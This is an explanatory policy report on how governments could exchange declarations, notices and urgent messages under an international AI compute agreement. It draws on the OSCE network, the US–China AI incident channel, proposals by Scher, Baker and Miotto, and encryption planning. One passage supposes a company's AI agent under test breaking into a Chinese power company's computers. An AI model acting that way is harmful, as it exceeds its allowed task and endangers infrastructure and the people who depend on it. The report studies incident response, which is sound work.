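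The declaration of ownership resembles the OSCE's annual force data. The declaration of use goes further because it would include the trained model itself, the data and the code, whereas OSCE states do not send each other the blueprints of their tanks. Baker and colleagues therefore propose secure hardware that would test the declared material and release only a small amount of information, such as whether the material complied with the rules. This would protect trade secrets. Their framework does not specify how governments would send each other messages, and mentions only that, with "appropriate communication channels", a host government could be expected to report violations on its own territory.

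Their higher threshold would be easier to check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Most of the clusters that Scher and colleagues want states to declare would be far below that size. But Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, rules that cover only large sites would be easy to evade. Baker and colleagues would count scattered chips together if one organisation controlled them, but verifiers would still have to find the chips.

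Harack and colleagues focus on how one state could prove to another what its chips have calculated. One of their schemes would put special checking devices in data centres and run the checks in a separate data centre that both sides had verified. They think states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. A state would still have to report where its chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven, including the Oxford report, had a registry of chip locations, but only five had reporting of compute use.

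The reporting duties in the two more specific proposals fall into regular data, advance notices and urgent messages, much as they do on the OSCE network.

| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Clusters above 16 H100s; training runs above 10²² calculations | Thousands of high-end chips, used for several months |
| Regular data | Register of clusters, within 120 days and then every 90 days | Clusters owned, and what they were used for; frequency left open |
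| Advance notices | Chip transfers, 14 days; training runs, before they start; withdrawal from the agreement, 12 months | None in the framework |
| Urgent messages | Questions about compliance, with replies due in 36 hours and 5 days; discovery of a banned training run | Requests for clarification; violations that a host government discovers; no deadlines |
| Recipient | A new agency, which informs the United States and China; questions also go to the state concerned | A government body or a third party |
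| Channel between governments | Hotlines and secure US–China channels in the early stages; no network described | Not specified |

### The US–China incident channel

US and Chinese officials have started with urgent messages, discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported the discussions on 21 September, a day after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Experts saw room for the two countries to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cyber security, despite their rivalry and accusations of AI theft.

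Presidents Trump and Xi then held a two-day summit in Washington that ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But on 25 September the White House announced a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and said the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both statements.

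The American and Chinese statements differ slightly. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on this name, yet the Chinese statement in English still uses "AI". The White House promised the next round of talks by November, a date that *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) repeats, while Beijing's version was "in November". Such differences hardly matter in a press release but could in an urgent message, because an officer on duty in Beijing would need to know whether an "SI incident" can involve any AI system or only the most capable ones.

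Neither version of the sentence about the channel defines an incident, sets a deadline or names the offices that would send and receive messages. Neither version commits either country to report chips, data centres or training runs. The two governments announced an agreement to establish the channel, so it was not yet operating at the time.

Even a simple channel could be useful. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. The Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A message within hours could explain what had happened and how to stop the agent. A register of American data centres would not help in this case. The American risk reduction centre already handles cyber incidents, so it could probably run the American side of the channel.

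### Military AI and the Vienna Document

One AI proposal discusses the OSCE network itself, but it concerns weapons rather than compute. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) suggests that states use the Vienna Document as a model for voluntary openness about military AI. Miotto works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre.

Under Miotto's proposal, states would add military AI to the information they exchange on defence planning, including budgets, research and new doctrines. They would show each other new types of weapons equipped with AI, as the Vienna Document already requires for new types of major weapons. They would also share details of incidents, such as where they happened, which weapon was involved and what went wrong. OSCE states could do this over the Communications Network, and Miotto recommends that countries elsewhere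 build a similar network.

One of Miotto's examples is a drone that strays into a rival's airspace because its AI navigation system has failed. The rival might think the flight was deliberate, so the drone's owner would need to explain quickly, but would not have to reveal the software. Miotto thinks states are unlikely to let others inspect their software, so he concentrates on equipment and on what governments intend to do with it.

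He considers only AI in the kinds of equipment that the Vienna Document covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft, and leaves out warships and nuclear command systems. His exchange would therefore include a tank that steers itself but not a data centre with 100,000 chips. The compute proposals would probably cover the data centre but not the tank, since the chips in one tank are unlikely to match the capacity of 16 H100s.

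Incident reports are probably the most valuable part of the plan. But as of March 2025, no state had used the Vienna Document's existing procedure for hazardous incidents, so governments may not use it to report a faulty navigation system either.

Miotto doubts that the states will update the Vienna Document soon, given the war in Ukraine, so he proposes voluntary measures. He cites as precedent the OSCE's cyber measures, which the states continued to expand in 2016, after Russia had seized Crimea.

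## Whether an AI compute agreement would need a shared channel

The OSCE has stations in the capitals of almost all its 57 participating states, but a compute agreement couldn't simply use them. China, Japan and South Korea do not belong to the OSCE, and neither does Taiwan, where most AI chips come from. The parties would have to build their own system or do without one.

Whether an AI compute agreement would need a shared channel depends mainly on how many governments take part and what they have to tell each other. Two governments need only a direct link. Around ten would probably benefit from a shared channel for messages that all of them must receive, unless they report to an agency instead. The published compute proposals give little detail on how messages would be sent, so this answer is an inference from the OSCE's record, the experience of the risk reduction centres and some arithmetic.

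### One notice among ten states

Suppose the parties are Canada, China, France, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Linking every pair directly would take 45 links, while linking each party to a hub would take ten. In this invented exchange, Canada declares a new data centre and Japan questions the figure. The five days allowed for a reply come from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

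| Date | Message | With direct links | With a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Canada declares a data centre in Alberta with 20,000 chips | Canada sends nine copies | Canada sends one, and the server delivers nine |
| 4 March | Japan asks why satellite pictures show cooling for about 30,000 | Japan sends nine copies, eight of them for information | Japan sends one |
| 8 March | Canada replies that the company left out a second hall | Canada sends nine copies | Canada sends one |
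| 9 March | Canada corrects its declaration to 30,000 chips | Canada sends nine copies | Canada sends one |

The two governments send a total of 36 copies over direct links, but only four messages through a hub, because the server makes the 36 deliveries. Software can send copies automatically, so saving this work is a weak argument for a hub.

The risk that states' records will differ is a better reason to have a server. Suppose India's station loses its connection on 9 March and misses Canada's correction. A server would store the correction and deliver it when India reconnects. Without a server, Canada's station has to keep trying to send it. If the station stops trying and nobody notices, India's list will show 20,000 chips in Alberta while everyone else's shows 30,000. India might later accuse Canada of hiding 10,000 chips that Canada had declared.

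Canada could also deliberately report 20,000 to China and 30,000 to Japan. With direct links, each would hold a genuine message from Canada without knowing about the other's. Digital signatures, which show who wrote a message and that nobody has changed it, would expose Canada only if China and Japan compared their copies. The parties could make comparison easier by keeping a common list of all messages, with a short code for each that changes if the text does. Somebody would have to maintain that list, so the parties would still need a small hub.

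An OSCE-style hub would not prevent this trick by itself, because senders on the OSCE network choose their recipients. Canada could send two states different messages, and only someone with access to the central log would see both. To give everyone the same record, the station software would have to send every declaration to all the parties and not let the sender change the recipients. This is an inference from the OSCE's experience, and none of the compute proposals includes such a rule.

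### The case for a direct link

A link between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips made there. The US government could get figures for much of the world's total, including compute abroad, from five American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

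Two governments can also agree faster and change their rules more easily. For this reason, Scher and colleagues keep the number of states that must approve changes as small as possible, though they want wide membership. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after a single summit. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The incident channel was still a plan on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, though the CSCE states also needed one to two years to install their network after agreeing on it.

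A chip register would be less likely to leak if it went to one recipient rather than nine. If each recipient had a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, and leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 5% with one recipient and 37% with nine. (The 5% is invented.) Two governments have kept such data between themselves before. Scher and colleagues point out that START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, included a classified agreement on exchanging site coordinates and diagrams.

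A direct link would also be protected from disputes among other governments. The OSCE had no agreed budget for years because its members disagreed, often about matters unrelated to military data. Washington and Beijing would each pay for their own office and would not need a third government's consent. These are good reasons to start with two parties, and they would be decisive if two parties were enough.

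That is doubtful, because the remaining 18% is equivalent to about three million H100s. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million. Scher and colleagues would ban even training runs that 100,000 H100s could finish in under three hours. They expect an agreement between only the United States and China to hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up.

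The number of countries an agreement would need to include is also likely to grow. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous training needs fewer chips, more actors will be able to violate an agreement. A government with too few chips to be worth including in 2027 might therefore need to be included in 2030.

Trade also passes through other countries, which a link between Washington and Beijing would not include. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, such as two customs services classifying a product differently, so somebody would have to ask Malaysia about the gap.

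The United States could postpone negotiations over a shared channel by signing separate agreements with Malaysia, Japan and the others. Each new partner would need only one link, to Washington. The American government would become a hub, able to read every message and decide what to pass on. China would probably not accept that, and would have reason to build a similar hub of its own. Only the two largest powers would then have complete information.

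Countries in the middle would have the most to lose without a shared channel. Douglas found that large states treat multilateral organisations as one channel among many, while small states see them as a safety net because they can act together there to balance powerful states. The Netherlands and South Korea are small in AI compute but have some bargaining power, since their companies supply the machines for making advanced chips and much of the memory those chips use. They could ask for access to the declarations in return for controlling exports.

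### When an agency is enough

Under a third design, states report to an agency instead of to each other. They would not need a network among themselves if the agency received every declaration, had inspectors who could check them, and reached findings that governments believed. India, for example, would not need to see Japan's chip register, just as it does not need to see Japan's uranium accounts, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps confidential.

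An agency would handle the Malaysian case well. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires both the sending and the receiving state to co-ordinate an international chip transfer, including its route and receipt, with the agency. If the exporter reported 5,000 chips and the importer 4,000, the agency would see the gap without showing either government the other's records.

Ten governments that report securely to an agency need ten links to one centre, just as they would on a shared network, so the equipment could be almost the same. The agency keeps the messages it receives, whereas the OSCE's servers pass them on. The parties could therefore start with an agency that forwards nothing, and later let it forward some types of message without rebuilding the system. Starting with a shared network and restricting it later is harder, because a government can't take back a register that it has already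 sent to nine others.

But an agency can be as vulnerable to disputes as a direct link is. In the draft, only the members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, pay for the agency's regular budget, and they must all agree on it. India couldn't block the budget, which is an improvement on the OSCE, where any of the 57 states can. A dispute between the United States and China could still leave the agency without money and the other eight parties without their reporting system.

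Member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) try to reach consensus, but they can break such deadlocks by a two-thirds majority vote after a 24-hour delay, as Schaller explains. The United States and China might well refuse a rule that let the other eight outvote them, but they could still agree that the previous year's budget continues until the parties adopt a new one.

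Agencies also take time to build, and the draft's first registers are due within 120 days. Schaller counts about 385 IAEA inspectors from around 80 countries, and nobody could recruit and train even a quarter of that number in four months. For the first year or more, governments would probably have to exchange declarations directly or through their embassies, whatever the agreement provided.

With an inspection agency, governments would still need to send each other urgent messages. After a break-in by an AI agent, the two governments involved need to talk within hours, and an inspector in a third country can't answer on behalf of either. The United States and Russia both accept the IAEA's role in nuclear matters, but they still notify each other directly of missile launches.

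### Different routes for different messages

Each design has strengths, so the parties could use more than one. The routes below seem to follow from the arguments so far, but no published proposal sets them out in this form.

| Message | Two parties | About ten parties |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an AI incident | Direct link | Direct link to the states affected, then a notice to everyone on the shared channel |
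| Register of sites and chips | Direct link | The agency, if there is one; otherwise the shared channel |
| Planned chip transfer | Direct link | The agency, which compares the two ends; otherwise the shared channel |
| Question about compliance, and the reply | Direct link | Shared channel, with copies to all |
| Code, training data and models | Inspectors see them at the site | Inspectors see them at the site |

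The strongest reason for a shared channel is that every member would see the others' questions and replies. When the Baltic states questioned Belarus in February 2022, the other OSCE governments also received the reply and could judge how evasive it was. If Japan asked Canada about Alberta in private, Canada could give a poor answer with few consequences. If eight other governments could also read the answer, a poor one would at least be embarrassing. But a government that expects nine others to read its answer will probably reveal less.

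Running several systems does not have to cost much more than running one. The American risk reduction centre already handles several from one office. A smaller country would find this harder, so one terminal and one set of forms would suit it better than three of each.

The incident link also needs routine traffic. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. A line reserved for emergencies may go unused for years, like the Vienna Document's procedure for hazardous incidents, and the officer on duty when a crisis comes would then be using it for the first time. If the two governments also sent their quarterly chip registers over the link, both offices would know before a crisis that the equipment worked and who was at the other end.

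### How far the OSCE precedent carries

The OSCE is a good guide to sending messages among many governments that don't trust each other, but a poorer one to the content of a compute declaration. An army's general staff can order a brigade to count its tanks, but a ministry needs a law before it can order Microsoft to count its chips. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States implemented through a 1998 act of Congress and regulations for industry. The act came more than a year after the Convention took effect, and a similar delay would be far too long for a register due within 120 days.

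Governments may also not know which chips their companies own, or may not want to say. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute. Leaving these chips out would make China's register badly wrong, but including them would show the United States which companies had evaded its export controls. A compute agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips that states declare on time, although OSCE states have never needed one to declare their tanks.

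The figures are also commercially valuable, because competitors could learn a lot about a company's plans from a register of how many chips it has, of which type, and how they are connected. Scher and colleagues mention a rule among intelligence services that nobody may pass on shared information without the originator's permission. But it is hard to tell who has broken such a rule, and Russia evidently learned of OSCE messages that other states had withheld from it. A company should therefore assume that anything its government shares with some states will eventually reach the states it left out.

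The shared channel should probably carry less than the draft's register contains. It could give each site's rough capacity, owner and opening date, which other states can partly check from satellite images. The serial numbers and network details could go only to the agency. For this part of the agreement, the OPCW is a better model than the OSCE because it has long handled declarations from private factories.

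Taiwan is a harder problem for a shared network than for an agency. Taiwan would need a station on a network between states, and China would almost certainly see that as recognition of a rival government. An agency could receive the production figures of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, under a special arrangement, as the IAEA already does for Taiwan's nuclear material. The IAEA has also managed a similar problem in Abkhazia, a territory that had broken away from Georgia. Schaller notes that it inspected a nuclear research institute there in 2005.

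Data centres also change much faster than armies. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, which is about a 2.5-fold increase each year. If a country's total capacity grew at that rate, a register that was accurate on its first day would miss about 20% of the capacity after 90 days. A yearly return like the OSCE's would miss about 60% by the end of the year. An agreement that limited chips would slow this growth, but not immediately. The parties would therefore need more frequent reports or, better, a notice whenever a site grows by more than an agreed amount. Parties to the CFE Treaty sent similar notices when a unit's holdings changed by 10% or more.

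Reporting this often is a reason to use data files from the start. The OSCE states exchanged their data in paper books for years, which was workable because a brigade seldom moves between December and March.

### What the parties would have to settle in advance

The OSCE's history suggests several requirements for a shared channel. The OSCE's problems are documented, but applying them to AI compute is an inference.

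A shared reporting format requires shared definitions. The OSCE states had no common terms when they took up cyber security. According to the text of the OSCE measures, they promised to exchange lists of national terminology and left a shared glossary for "the longer term". That is acceptable for voluntary talks, but counting chips requires agreed definitions. Scher and colleagues would count chips together if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second or work together on one task. Three servers with eight H100s each would have to be declared if they were in one building, because their 24 chips exceed the limit of 16. The format would still have to specify whether two buildings on one campus are one place. It would also need a line for broken chips, which Scher and colleagues' draft treats as working until somebody certifies their destruction.

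All the parties should approve the formats before they sign, because some may otherwise not use them. As rough evidence, Douglas reports that a small group of OSCE states introduced a voluntary questionnaire on children and armed conflict without a consensus decision, and only 15 of the 57 states answered it in 2024. Another voluntary questionnaire, on women, peace and security, received 40 answers. The different subjects may explain part of this gap.

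Receipts take little effort and proved useful in the 2025 dispute between Russia and the United States over late notices. On a compute channel, the deadline for a reply should start when the message reaches the station, because a government could otherwise gain time by leaving it unopened.

The parties also need to agree on who receives which data, including after a dispute. Since 2022, some OSCE states have left Russia off their recipient lists, although the Vienna Document gives them no procedure for doing so. A compute agreement could let a party withhold its data from another that has stopped reporting, provided it told all the parties and resumed sharing when the other did. Such a rule might make withholding more acceptable. Douglas notes that the states' control over one another discourages them from dropping out of the OSCE's exchanges, and a formal procedure might weaken that effect.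 But states withhold data anyway, and an announced suspension is easier to reverse than a silent one.

Neither the United States nor China could run the hub, since the other would suspect it of reading or delaying messages. A small secretariat in a country with few chips would be more acceptable. The host should have to give at least a year's notice before withdrawing, and there should be a backup server in another country, to avoid a scramble like the one after the Dutch withdrawal in 2001.

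End-to-end encryption would make the operator's neutrality less important, because the operator couldn't read the messages. But then the operator couldn't combine the registers into a searchable database like iMARS, which makes errors easier to spot. The parties could encrypt their questions and replies end to end and let the operator read the registers.

Funding for the channel should not depend on a yearly vote. A network of ten stations is cheap, so the parties could pay for five years of operation in advance. The channel would then keep running through most disputes over other matters, although a dispute that began late in the five years could still continue after the money ran out.

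### Encryption that the parties can replace

The 1990 plan for the OSCE's network did not include encryption, and the states later had to add it. A new channel should be able to change its encryption more easily, as recent events show. On 2 December 2026 the US signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), told operators of the country's national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some systems now in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for urgent action the same day.

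The danger does not seem immediate. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a joint statement by US agencies that the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". But the US government had already moved its own deadline for adopting quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030, and from 1 January 2027 new equipment for its national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. If negotiators designed a compute channel in 2027 with older algorithms, it would already be out of date when it was delivered.

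The newer algorithms may not last either. Otto also reports that Anthropic had just published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it offers no practical way to break them. The parties therefore shouldn't rely on any single algorithm. NSA advises buying equipment with enough processing power and memory for future algorithms, and warns that some security functions built into hardware may be impossible to update after purchase.

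Replacing an encryption algorithm is partly a diplomatic problem, because China might distrust a standard that the NSA recommends and the United States might distrust a Chinese one. The parties could encrypt each message twice, with one algorithm from each side, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both. They would also need a date after which stations reject the old method. If the operator decrypts messages and encrypts them again, each state can upgrade when it is ready, because the server can use the old method with one capital and the new one with another. With direct links or end-to-end encryption, both ends have to support the same method, so the slowest government delays all its partners.

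Some information would need protection for much longer than the rest. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A chip count from 2027 would be of little use to a spy in 2037, but the data centre's address would probably still be correct. The parties could keep the addresses off the network and deliver them by hand, as the OSCE states did with their official force data until 2022.
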